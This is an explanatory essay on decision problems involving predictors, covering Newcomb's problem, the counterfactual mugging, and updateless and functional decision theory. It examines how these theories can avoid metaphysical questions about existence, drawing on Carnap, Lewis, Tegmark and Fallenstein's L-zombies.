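# Deflating existence and instantiation in decision problems with predictors

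## Predictors and the questions about existence they raise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most of its problems, nothing outside the agent depends on how the agent reasons. For example, your decision about whether to take an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. A smaller family of problems adds a predictor, an agent or device that forecasts your choice and acts on the forecast. Informal writing often calls the predictor Omega and stipulates that it never lies.

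Some of these predictors act on what you would do in a situation that never arises. Trying to decide whether to hand over $100 has therefore led people to metaphysical questions. Does the situation that never arose exist in some sense? If the predictor worked by modelling you, was the model a person, and was it you? Could you be the model now? These questions are unlikely to be settled soon, so several writers, many of them on the discussion forum LessWrong, have looked for ways to choose well without answering them.

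### Three problems with a predictor

Newcomb's problem is the oldest of the three. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put the million in box B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), 99% of the predictor's past predictions were right. The set-up is fantastical, but Spencer, in a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, mentions that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

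A variant by Gary Drescher makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it expects that you would leave box A behind if you saw both boxes full. If you do see both full, should you still leave the $1,000? If the predictor never errs and you would take both, then box B is empty, and you miss out on $1,000,000 because of what you would have done in a situation you never face.

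The counterfactual mugging is stranger still. In Nesov's (2009) version, Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again. You had no warning of the game, so you could not bind yourself in advance, for instance by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused.

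Call each way the problem can turn out a branch. From inside the tails branch, paying is a plain loss. Before the toss it looked different, and Nesov gives the sum. Someone who would pay can expect

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950,

while someone who would refuse can expect $0.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so a quantum coin would leave a version of you who really did collect the $10,000. Nesov therefore asks the reader to assume a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in the overwhelming bulk of such worlds. Paying then brings you what Nesov calls "only counterfactual benefit".

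### What four theories recommend

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory (CDT) | take both | take both | keep the $100 |
| Evidential decision theory (EDT) | take B only | take both | keep the $100 |
| Updateless decision theory (UDT) | take B only | take B only | pay |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | take B only | take B only | pay |

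CDT is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In all three problems, the boxes are already full or empty, or the coin has already landed, and your choice can't change that. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only box B, whatever box B holds, and keeping your $100 leaves you $100 richer than paying it, whatever Omega would have done on heads.

Under EDT, you choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, your expected payoff is $990,000 given that you one-box and $11,000 given that you two-box. If box B is transparent and you can see the million in it, your choice gives you no further news about the million, and taking box A adds $1,000. Similarly, after Omega's announcement, the only news from paying would be that you were $100 poorer.

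EDT chooses differently when the box is transparent than when it is opaque because it updates, which means it changes its probabilities in light of an observation and decides by the changed probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares count an odd consequence of this against EDT. An EDT agent on the way to the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the contents of box B will lead it to act in a way it can already foresee and regret.

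Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you follow the policy that looks best before you take any observation into account. A policy is a rule fixing what you do in every situation you might face. In Newcomb's problem you see nothing informative before choosing, and one-boxing comes out ahead by the same margin as under EDT. With transparent boxes and a 99% reliable predictor, the policy of taking B alone when it is full and both boxes when it is empty has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. In the mugging, the policy of paying is worth Nesov's $4,950.

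Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the probabilities you start from. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would not have paid Omega. If you own a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p*, and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega earns $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing earns $10,000 × *p*. Paying is therefore the better policy only while *p* is below about one third.

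Under FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that procedure is carried out. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A competent prediction of your choice is related to your choice in the same way, so when you imagine yourself one-boxing, you should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT in which the agent selects a policy, and such an agent pays Omega for the same reason a UDT agent does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalization of UDT.

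FDT and EDT differ in more than updating, though the table might suggest otherwise. They also disagree about the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not work by forecasting anyone's decision.

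Defenders of two-boxing reply that Newcomb's problem pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and that anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They add that a CDT agent told about the transparent boxes in advance would bind itself to take only one. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though you had.

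But their chief argument, that FDT agents get rich, is weaker in the mugging than in the box problems. Someone who leaves $1,000 behind in front of two full boxes goes home with a million dollars, but someone who pays Omega goes home with $100 less, and anyone who profits does so in a branch that did not happen. You can't settle that case by asking who ends up rich unless you have already decided whose riches count, and it is tempting to decide that by asking who exists.

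### Four questions that are easy to run together

When Omega reports tails, does the heads branch exist, or is it only a description of what might have happened? If it exists as fully as the tails branch, your $100 buys someone else $10,000, and paying looks like an excellent investment on their behalf. If it doesn't exist, the $100 seems to buy nothing. The question applies to the whole unrealised branch, including its money and other objects.

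Whether the predictor's model of you is a person is a separate question, because the model exists in the predictor's own world and need not be in any unrealised branch. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it might be a mental model, a set of notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Hardly anyone will worry about the welfare of the notes, but that concern is harder to dismiss for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce your whole train of thought.

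Another question is whether the model carries out the same procedure as you. FDT depends on the answer, because it tells you to choose as if you were settling the output of everything that carries out your procedure. A physical process instantiates an abstract procedure when it carries that procedure out. A predictor might forecast your choice correctly without instantiating anything like your reasoning, for example by noticing that people with your taste in music nearly always one-box. Conversely, a device might instantiate your procedure exactly without being conscious. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full statement of FDT requires a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations.

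Finally, hearing Omega say "tails" may not tell you that you are in the real branch. If the coin lands heads, Omega also has to work out how you would respond to hearing "tails", and if it does so with a rich enough simulation, something in it hears the same words and has the same thoughts about them. This uncertainty can matter even to theories that update. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that it changes how CDT and EDT agents reason about the transparent boxes. A simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, so an agent who might be simulated has a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

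Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone who thinks every possible world exists can still deny that notes on scratch paper are conscious, and someone certain that there is only one world can still wonder whether she is a simulation inside it.

### Deflating, dissolving and denying

Deflating a notion means keeping the word but denying that it names a deep fact on which the decision depends. Dissolving a question means showing that it needs no answer and explaining why it seemed to need one. Neither is the same as denying that something exists.

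Suppose Omega asks three people for $100. Anna refuses because she thinks the heads branch does not exist and that money in a non-existent branch is no money. Ben pays because he thinks the heads branch is as real as this one and that somebody in it is now $10,000 better off. Both base their decision on metaphysics. Clara works out which policy she prefers, given two branches and their probabilities, and acts on that. She has deflated the notion of a branch's existence, since she speaks of "the heads branch" as freely as Ben does but holds no view about what sort of thing it is. If she can also explain why Anna and Ben felt they needed to know whether the branch exists, she has dissolved the question. One possible explanation is that in everyday problems, where nobody predicts you, what you would have done in other branches makes no difference to what you get in this one, so the habit of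 ignoring unrealised branches does no harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares take a modestly deflationary view of the hypotheticals an agent uses to weigh its options. The agent builds one for each act, picturing how things would go. They regard these hypotheticals as tools for computing expected utility, like notes on scratch paper, and explicitly not as possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. An FDT agent who imagines two-boxing need not suppose that a two-boxing world exists anywhere.

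A deflationary response can also go too far by dismissing the decision problem itself. Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave EDT its classic form, at first accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems but later compared them to Escher's staircase. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, takes this comparison to mean that we know such a problem cannot exist, even though we can find no local flaw in it. On that view there is nothing to decide. People who deflate existence still accept that there is a decision to make, and they must still answer Omega yes or no.

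The classic model for their approach is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). Carnap begins by observing that to talk about a new kind of entity, you must first introduce a linguistic framework, which is a set of new expressions with rules for using them. Questions about existence asked inside the framework, which he calls internal questions, have ordinary answers. You can find out whether there is a white piece of paper on your desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred by calculating. Even "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer inside the framework of arithmetic, since five is a number.

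Philosophers who argue over whether numbers exist must therefore be asking about the framework as a whole, from outside it. Carnap objects that they have never given this external question any content that could make an answer true or false. Being real, in the scientific sense, means having a place in the system, which the system itself does not have. The remaining question is the practical one of whether to use the framework's language. The answer depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple the language is, and these are all matters of degree. Carnap says that if the language of things works well, it is advisable to use it, but this does not confirm that the world of things is real.

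Carnap's distinction applies fairly easily to predictors, though he was not writing about them. "Did the coin land heads?" is an internal question in everyday talk about things, and the answer is no. "Does this problem have a heads branch?" is an internal question in the language of decision trees, and the answer is yes, because whoever drew the tree included one. "Does the heads branch *really* exist?" is an external question. On Carnap's approach, it comes down to whether to use a representation with both branches when you decide what to do.

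Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that philosophers widely regard Carnap's distinction as long since refuted, mainly because of W. V. Quine's criticisms, though Bird thinks those criticisms leave the central points untouched. Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, takes up a reading by Matti Eklund on which a framework is just a natural language such as English. Decision theory raises a further difficulty, because Carnap tells us to choose frameworks by how well they serve our purposes, and CDT and UDT disagree about whether a gain on heads still belongs among your purposes once you know that the coin landed tails. Carnap's approach turns an argument over whether the heads branch exists into an argument over whether to count it, which is probably progress but doesn't settle the disagreement.

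### "Actual" as a word like "here"

The philosopher David Lewis believed that other possible worlds exist. In *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), he argues that "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the circumstances in which someone utters it. Just as "here" refers to the speaker's place and "present" to the time of speaking, "actual" refers, at any world, to that world. Ours is the actual world only in the sense in which this is the present moment. Lewis thinks we can't defend our picture of the actual world as the one solid, vivid world among countless ghostly ones.

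Lewis's best evidence for the indexical analysis of "actual" is that it explains how you know that you are actual. You could not learn this from any feature of your surroundings, because people in unactualised worlds have the same features in theirs. Lewis writes that "some unactualized dollars buy no less (unactualized) bread", and some unactualised philosophers are no less sure that they are actual. So you know it either in some utterly mysterious way or in the way you know that you are here. "I am actual" is true whenever anyone in any world says it, which is why doubting it is absurd. It does not follow that all worlds are actual, any more than it follows that all times are present. Lewis suspects that "real" is an indexical too, which would mean that "all worlds are equally real" is also a mistake.

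Realists about other worlds disagree about actuality. Bricker (2014), in *Absolute Actuality Plurality of Worlds*, divides them into those who follow Lewis in putting all worlds on a par and those who think actuality is an absolute distinction between worlds. You can also accept Lewis's account of the word "actual" without believing in other worlds.

On Lewis's indexical account, you are certainly in the actual branch of the mugging, but the person in the heads branch, if there is one, would be equally right to say the same. Your being actual therefore marks no deep difference between the two of you. A CDT agent can accept this and still keep the $100, because indexical facts can matter to a decision. That it is *now* five to nine is an indexical fact, and it matters a great deal to someone with a nine o'clock train. Lewis's account removes a metaphysical reason for favouring your own branch,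 but it doesn't rule out favouring it.

The account also does not help with the worry that you might be the predictor's simulation. A simulation running on a computer in this world is part of this world, so if it said "I am actual", that would be true even though it is a simulation.

### Tegmark's hypothesis

Several proposals for doing without existence start from an idea of the cosmologist Max Tegmark. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), he proposes a theory with a single postulate, that physical existence is equivalent to mathematical existence. A mathematical structure is a collection of abstract entities with relations between them and no other properties. For example, the group with two elements is the same structure whether you label its elements 0 and 1 or "even" and "odd", as long as the table for combining them is the same. Tegmark follows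 the mathematician David Hilbert in holding that a structure exists mathematically if it is free from contradiction. Some structures are complex enough to contain self-aware substructures, Tegmark's term for observers such as us, and these perceive themselves as living in a physically real world.

One argument for the postulate is that the alternatives look arbitrary. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. A structure in which the ratio is 1,996 is just as good mathematically, so anyone who thinks that only some structures exist physically can't explain why ours does and that one doesn't.

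Nine years later, Tegmark (2007) added a more ambitious argument in *The Mathematical Universe*. If there is an external reality completely independent of humans, a complete description of it must make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts. The description must therefore be free of what Tegmark calls baggage, words that carry a human meaning beyond the equations, and he argues that only a mathematical structure can be described that way. If the world is isomorphic to such a structure, meaning that their parts match one to one and every relation is preserved, Tegmark sees no meaningful sense in which they are two things, so he concludes that the world is a mathematical structure.

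In *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), Jeremy Butterfield objects to the final step, arguing that the premises show at most that the physical world instantiates a mathematical structure, not that it *is* one. A tabletop, for example, instantiates a rectangle but is made of wood. The relation between something abstract and the physical thing that instantiates it also causes problems for FDT, though in Butterfield's objection the physical thing is the universe. Tegmark replies to views of this kind that anything the world has beyond its mathematical structure has no observable effects.

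If Tegmark is right, running a simulation makes little difference to whether the simulated universe exists. That universe's whole history is a fixed mathematical object that a computer could store without computing anything. A complete description might fit on a memory stick, and Tegmark finds it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether the universe it describes is real. A predictor's notes and a predictor's running simulation would then have the same bearing on whether the person they describe exists.

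The hypothesis can be read as a claim about what exists or as a way to deflate the notion of existence. The first reading is extremely extravagant, since it implies that the heads branch exists and so does every other consistent structure. (In 2007 Tegmark suggested a narrower version, limited to structures whose relations a computer could work out in a finite number of steps.) Tegmark points to the second reading in a footnote to the 1998 paper, where he remarks that the theory could drop the notion of physical existence entirely, leaving only the claim that if a structure contains a self-aware substructure, that substructure will perceive itself as existing in a physically real world.

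The two readings have the same practical consequence for someone facing Omega. If everything consistent exists, or if "exists" adds nothing to "is consistent", then existence can't distinguish the branch where you lose $100 from the branch where you collect $10,000. Something else has to determine how much each branch counts. Tegmark gives all structures equal statistical weight when predicting observations, but that doesn't yet settle how much weight each should have in a choice.

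The hypothesis also provides fewer worlds than a decision theorist might want. It includes a world in which the coin landed heads, since that is consistent, but it excludes the inconsistent worlds in which 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336, or in which your decision procedure gives an output other than the one it actually gives for the same input.

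## Writing the decision problem without saying which worlds exist

Wei Dai came to updateless decision theory by thinking about Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If that is true, Dai wondered, what consequences could a choice have except logical ones? A choice can't add a structure to mathematics or remove one, but what happens in the structures that contain you depends logically on what you decide. The theory turned out not to depend on Tegmark's hypothesis. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a procedure that an agent can follow without settling which structures exist.

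### The procedure

Suppose you are the decision algorithm of an AI, and you know your own source code, S. You receive an input X, a string containing all your memories and everything your senses have reported. You have to return an output string Y, which is your decision. Being told to run S doesn't help, because the question is what S ought to be.

Suppose a computer program computes the whole history of a world with you in it. At some point this world program calls S with an input, gets an output and continues from there. If S returns Y on input X, then every world program that calls S on X gets Y, and you can trace what happens next. The same is true of a world program that contains a different subroutine, such as a predictor, that always gives the same outputs as S.

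The agent then decides as follows:

1. It has a list of world programs that it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. E1 stands for a complete record of how P1 runs, E2 for a record of how P2 runs, and so on.
2. It has a utility function U, which gives a number to each combination of runs (E1, E2, E3, ...) according to how much the agent would like the programs to run that way.
3. When it receives X, it takes each possible output Y in turn and works out how the programs would run if S returned Y on X. Since it may not be able to work this out exactly, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of runs.
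4. It returns the Y for which the sum of P_Y(E1, E2, E3, ...) × U(E1, E2, E3, ...), taken over all the combinations, is highest.

The probabilities in step 3 are unusual because how a program runs is a mathematical fact. The agent is uncertain about it only in the way you might be uncertain about a distant digit of π. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these probabilities, and lists the proper treatment of such uncertainty as an open problem.

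None of the four steps requires the agent to pick out one program as the real one. The agent also never rules out a program because it conflicts with X. The input only determines which of its outputs the agent is choosing. If a program never calls S on X, and nothing else in it depends on what S returns on X, it adds the same amount to the sum for every Y, so the agent can ignore it. The agent doesn't need to set that program's probability to zero and scale up the others, as it would in updating.

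Dai argues that an agent like this can still learn, using the example of an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. Balls are drawn one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, and it wants the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

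Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates would reason that four of the remaining nine balls are red, and say 4/9. Dai's agent considers what to return on the input "red". Its answer doesn't affect the runs in which the first ball is white, so the agent can ignore those runs. In the other runs, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the agent states the true proportion, so Dai's agent also says 4/9.

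The agent acts as if it had updated because its response to "red" has no effect on what happens when it sees "white". Most decisions are like this. Updating and Dai's procedure can give different answers only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in runs where it observes something else. A predictor can create that kind of connection.

### The counterfactual mugging as two programs

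For the counterfactual mugging, the list needs two programs that differ only in how the coin lands. In the tails program, Omega asks for $100, so S receives the input "tails". In the heads program, Omega works out what S would return on "tails" and gives S $10,000 if the answer is "pay". If utility is just money and the two programs count equally, the procedure reproduces Nesov's sum.

| Output on input "tails" | Heads program | Tails program | Sum |
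|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | 0 |

(Dai's own version swaps heads and tails and starts the agent off with $100, so the sums are 5,050 and 100, but the gap is the same.)

The heads program counts even though S never receives the input "tails" in it, because Omega's prediction depends on what S would return. If Omega is fallible, P_Y reflects its error rate. If Omega is right 99% of the time whichever answer you would give, paying is worth 4,900 and refusing is worth 50. Paying is better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

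The 0.5 in the table has a different source. Dai points out that if what you want from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, you can express your preferences as a weight for each program plus a utility function for how each one runs. The 0.5s are these weights, so they belong to U and not to P_Y. Dai calls them a probability distribution, but you could read them in at least three ways:

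- as chances, because a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails;
- as degrees of reality, if you think that each branch makes up half of what there is;
- as degrees of concern, if you care equally about what happens in each branch.

The second reading is most natural for a quantum coin. In a comment under Dai's post, Gary Drescher says that paying is easier to justify in that case if many-worlds is true, because the original probabilities then correspond to something physical.

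All three readings give 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. The weights don't have to add up to one. If each program has a weight of 1, paying is worth 9,900 and refusing is still worth 0. Paying is worth more than refusing unless the tails program has at least 100 times the weight of the heads program. So Ben, who thinks both branches are real, and Clara, who has no opinion about it, can fill in the same table and reach the same decision.

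Dai's 2009 procedure had a flaw because it chose the output for one input at a time. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and offers you a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that sees heads and expects it would have taken $10 on tails will take $10. In 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole policy. Always taking $20 is worth $20, always taking $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. In the mugging, the agent responds to only one input, so the correction makes no difference.

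### Where existence claims can come back in

The procedure doesn't refer to existence, but somebody has to supply the list, the weights and the utility function, and beliefs about what exists can influence all three.

Dai introduces the list by supposing that you are unsure which program "our universe" corresponds to. This suggests listing the programs that might be the real one, which is a problem in Nesov's version of the mugging, where the coin is deterministic. A fully accurate program of the physical universe has the coin landing tails. Someone who lists only that program will find that paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, and will keep the $100 while following Dai's procedure exactly. To conclude that they should pay, they need a reason to also list a world where the coin lands heads, even though that never happened.

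Dai suggests making the list as long as possible by including all mathematical structures by default, for two reasons. First, we can't rule out that they all exist physically, which is still a claim about existence, though a cautious one. Second, we may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. Only the second reason avoids claims about existence, and it isn't obvious that people have such preferences.

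The weights raise the same issue. Someone could list both programs but give the heads program a weight of zero because the coin didn't land heads. Paying would again be worth −100. An agent that updates on "tails" does exactly this, so the procedure recommends paying only if the weights stay as they were before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong writer cousin_it, gives the two universes equal weight "by assumption" and adds that learning which one you are in changes nothing. The calculation therefore can't persuade anyone who rejects the assumption. Anna, who refuses to pay because she thinks the heads branch doesn't exist, can say that its correct weight is zero.

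Existence is hardest to keep out of the utility function, because people's preferences usually refer to the actual world. When you want your sister to be well, you probably don't mean that you want some program to contain a healthy sister. But U applies to complete runs of programs, and nothing in a run marks it as the actual one. If Lewis is right that "actual" works like "here", this is unsurprising, since a complete map doesn't mark "here" either. Dai counts how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs as a second open problem.

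Selfish preferences can get lost when the problem is written this way. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai says that one way to make an agent selfish, and the one open to UDT, is to give it an unchanging utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. A description written before the coin toss fits the person in the heads branch as well as the person in the tails branch. An agent with this utility function wants money for both of them, so it pays.

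A person who has just heard "tails" may want money only for the person now standing in front of Omega. That preference is indexical, because whom it favours depends on where you find yourself, and Dai's formalism has no way to represent it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai acknowledges that UDT deals with indexical values only by assuming that the agent has none. An agent with indexical values would be unstable, since before the toss it would want to change what it was going to want afterwards. People can have the preference despite this instability, and many of those who want to keep their $100 may have it.

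### Deferring to a less informed self

When Omega asks for the money, you know how the coin landed. The calculation that favours paying uses the probabilities you had before you knew. If you pay because of that calculation, you are deferring to an earlier self who knew less than you do, and you need a reason to do that.

A commenter under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* thought it obviously wrong to use your old probabilities when you have newer ones. Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty under Dai's post. Once you have seen the coin, your probability for heads is no longer 0.5, so a calculation made then doesn't give the answer you would have wanted beforehand. Dai replied that the agent keeps using the original probabilities whatever input it receives. This reply describes an agent that doesn't have the problem, but gives the rest of us no reason to imitate it. Stastny (2023) writes in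 *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* that choosing the updateless option over the updating one is, to a first approximation, doing something bad by your current lights.

Choosing policies instead of acts isn't enough to avoid the objection. If you compare policies given that the coin landed tails, the policy of paying costs you $100 and the policy of refusing costs nothing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that to act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you have to both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on what you have observed.

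Part of the updateless reply is that the earlier self is less ignorant than it sounds. For a doctor waiting for a scan, the best policy is to operate if it shows a tumour and not otherwise. She follows that policy by looking at the result, so UDT doesn't tell her to ignore it, which would be absurd. Her earlier self didn't know what the scan would show, but had a plan for each possible result. The same is true of the person facing Omega, whose plan includes an instruction for tails.

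Responding to your observation in the obvious way can also do badly in cases without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob will say 0 and she will lose nothing, so showing it seems like the obvious choice.

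But if Alice shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would want to commit to never showing it. An Alice who updates will show a low card anyway, so she can't keep a secret from anyone who understands her. Demski and Garrabrant consider this game equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, and I think it's the better argument of the two because it's much easier to imagine playing.

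Other replies appeal to the kind of person you would like to be. Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega had told you that you would have received $10,000 if you were someone who pays on tails. You would then wish you were. A commenter under Nesov's post concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X".

Another commenter gives a more everyday case. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and it loses. Several people thought you owe him the $100, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But you will still live next door to Bob, and you may want him to do this again. It's also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. You have no continuing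 relationship with Omega, so the case only weakly supports paying Omega.

The reply also applies when Omega asks for more. In one commenter's version, Omega would have explained how to build friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks you to murder 15 people. Another commenter answered that they would do it if Omega is trustworthy. Anyone who finds this appalling has to say either that the sum leaves something out or that it shouldn't always determine the choice.

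A more theoretical reply concerns stability. CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega when the time comes, though both would see the value of agreeing if asked early enough. So a CDT or EDT agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to stop being one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT.

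Stability gives you a reason to commit now to paying in future muggings but, as Stastny points out, no reason to pay if Omega approaches you before you have committed. Even a commitment you have already made may not cover cases where Omega made its prediction first. If you committed on CDT grounds, you won't pay in those cases, because your commitment can't have caused the prediction. You may still pay if you committed on EDT grounds, because the commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

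One could answer that you should honour the commitments you would have made at some earlier time, but it's hard to say how early. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) discusses this problem. If the commitments date from when the agent came into existence, we need to explain why it didn't make them then. Wyeth's answer is that no agent can think through every possible commitment at that moment, so it has to make some retroactively. On this view, updatelessness is partly a remedy for limited thinking time. If the commitments date from before the agent existed, the agent has to set aside nearly everything it has observed, including that it is conscious. Wyeth asks why those observations should rank below some theory of the multiverse, and where such a theory would come from.

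Demski and Garrabrant also identify a practical limit. Deferring to an earlier self makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation you might end up in. Real agents think of possibilities that their earlier selves never considered and so have no plan for. Someone who had never heard of predictors before Omega turned up would have to work out what they would have planned if they had foreseen the situation, and there may be more than one reasonable answer. By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

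## Deciding whether your experience shows that you exist

Even people willing to ignore how a coin landed would probably still take into account that they are here and having an experience. A thoroughgoing updateless agent ignores that too, which is one of Wyeth's objections to updatelessness. Benya Fallenstein examined this extreme case in *L-zombies! (L-zombies?)*, a February 2014 LessWrong post. Fallenstein concludes that you may infer from your experience that you physically exist, but shouldn't always act on the inference.

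### Minds that nobody runs

Philosophers use "zombie" for a human body whose brain does everything an ordinary brain does, including making the mouth say "I think, therefore I am", but which has no conscious experience. Fallenstein's L-zombie, or logical zombie, has no physical brain activity either. It is a computer program that would compute a particular person's thoughts and surroundings if anyone ran it. Nobody ever does, so it isn't conscious. Fallenstein makes the lack of consciousness part of the definition, so a program that is conscious without being run doesn't count as an L-zombie.

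A commenter asked whether a program becomes an L-zombie when the programmer types the last semicolon, the day before, or when she decides to write it. Fallenstein replied that nobody has to write it. The post assumes that the natural numbers exist as abstract objects, and any program can be encoded as a number, so every observer whom someone could in principle program exists at least as an L-zombie. Carnap would presumably have accepted this use of "exists", since it means no more here than it does in arithmetic.

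Fallenstein doubts that there are any L-zombies, because the universe seems to be spatially infinite and so probably contains every physically possible human brain. Cosmic inflation, many-worlds quantum mechanics and Tegmark's hypothesis all suggest other places where these brains might exist. But none of this is certain. Fallenstein also thinks that imagining a world where only some possible people exist can help us think about a world where they all exist but some count for more than others.

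### Why "I think, therefore I am" seems harmless

Suppose the universe is small, only some mathematically possible people exist physically, and only those people are conscious. The rest are L-zombies. You are sure you're conscious because you can feel your own experiences, but if somebody ran an L-zombie's program, it would say the same thing with the same confidence. If you therefore don't treat your experience as evidence, you have to compare how many possible experiences physically occur with how many don't. There are vastly more possible human experiences than a small universe has room for, so you should conclude that you are almost certainly an L-zombie.

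Fallenstein raises several objections to using physics as evidence that you exist. The argument from physics is that our universe seems to run on fairly simple rules, and simple hypotheses deserve a high prior probability. But physicists haven't found the exact rules, so we have no proof that simple ones exist. The real universe might also have simple rules while you belong to a simulation that has complicated rules and that nobody runs, and that hypothesis may have just as high a prior probability. You probably don't carry all of known physics in your head, so you can't check that it makes sense, and some possible simulation starts you off with false memories of having seen the evidence. Even if simple rules do govern the real universe, your only reason to think that running them would produce you is that you exist, which is the fact you agreed not to use.

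Fallenstein isn't willing to accept this conclusion, and tries to avoid it by asking what happens if everyone follows the rule "I think, therefore I am". A great many L-zombies wrongly conclude that they exist, while everyone who physically exists correctly concludes the same thing. So the thought is true whenever anybody actually experiences it.

This is an unusual way to justify a belief. Fallenstein compares rules by their results, giving no weight to mistakes that nobody experiences, and hasn't found any evidence that distinguishes you from an L-zombie. If you counted every mistake equally, the rule would do very badly, since in a small universe it gives the wrong answer for nearly every possible mind that follows it. Ignoring those mistakes seems reasonable, but only as long as they don't affect anyone.

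### Lewis's doubt about being actual

Lewis had used a similar doubt to argue against treating actuality as a special property that only some worlds have. If his unactualised philosophers have the same evidence as you, you couldn't know that you have the property and they don't, and Lewis found that absurd.

Why is it absurd to wonder whether we are actual, when philosophers tolerate the possibility that they are brains in vats? Schwarz, in *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives*, answers that the brain in a vat only shows that even an ideal theory of the world might be false, which doesn't sound too implausible. But we seem to have a guarantee, before looking at any evidence, that our own world is actual. Parsons (2013), in *Might I have been non-actual?*, reads the argument similarly. On this reading, Lewis thinks it is absurd even to ask how we know we are actual, so any theory of actuality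 that lets the question arise must be wrong, and he isn't demanding that a theory answer it.

Bricker, who defends the kind of view that Lewis attacked, agrees that you can't live with doubt about whether you are actual in the way you live with doubt about whether you are a brain in a vat. In everyday life you know that your arm is broken, because the possibility that you are a brain in a vat isn't relevant there. To know in the same way that you are actual, you would have to treat all merely possible situations as irrelevant. If only one world is actual, that would leave no relevant alternatives to the truth, so you would know every contingent fact.

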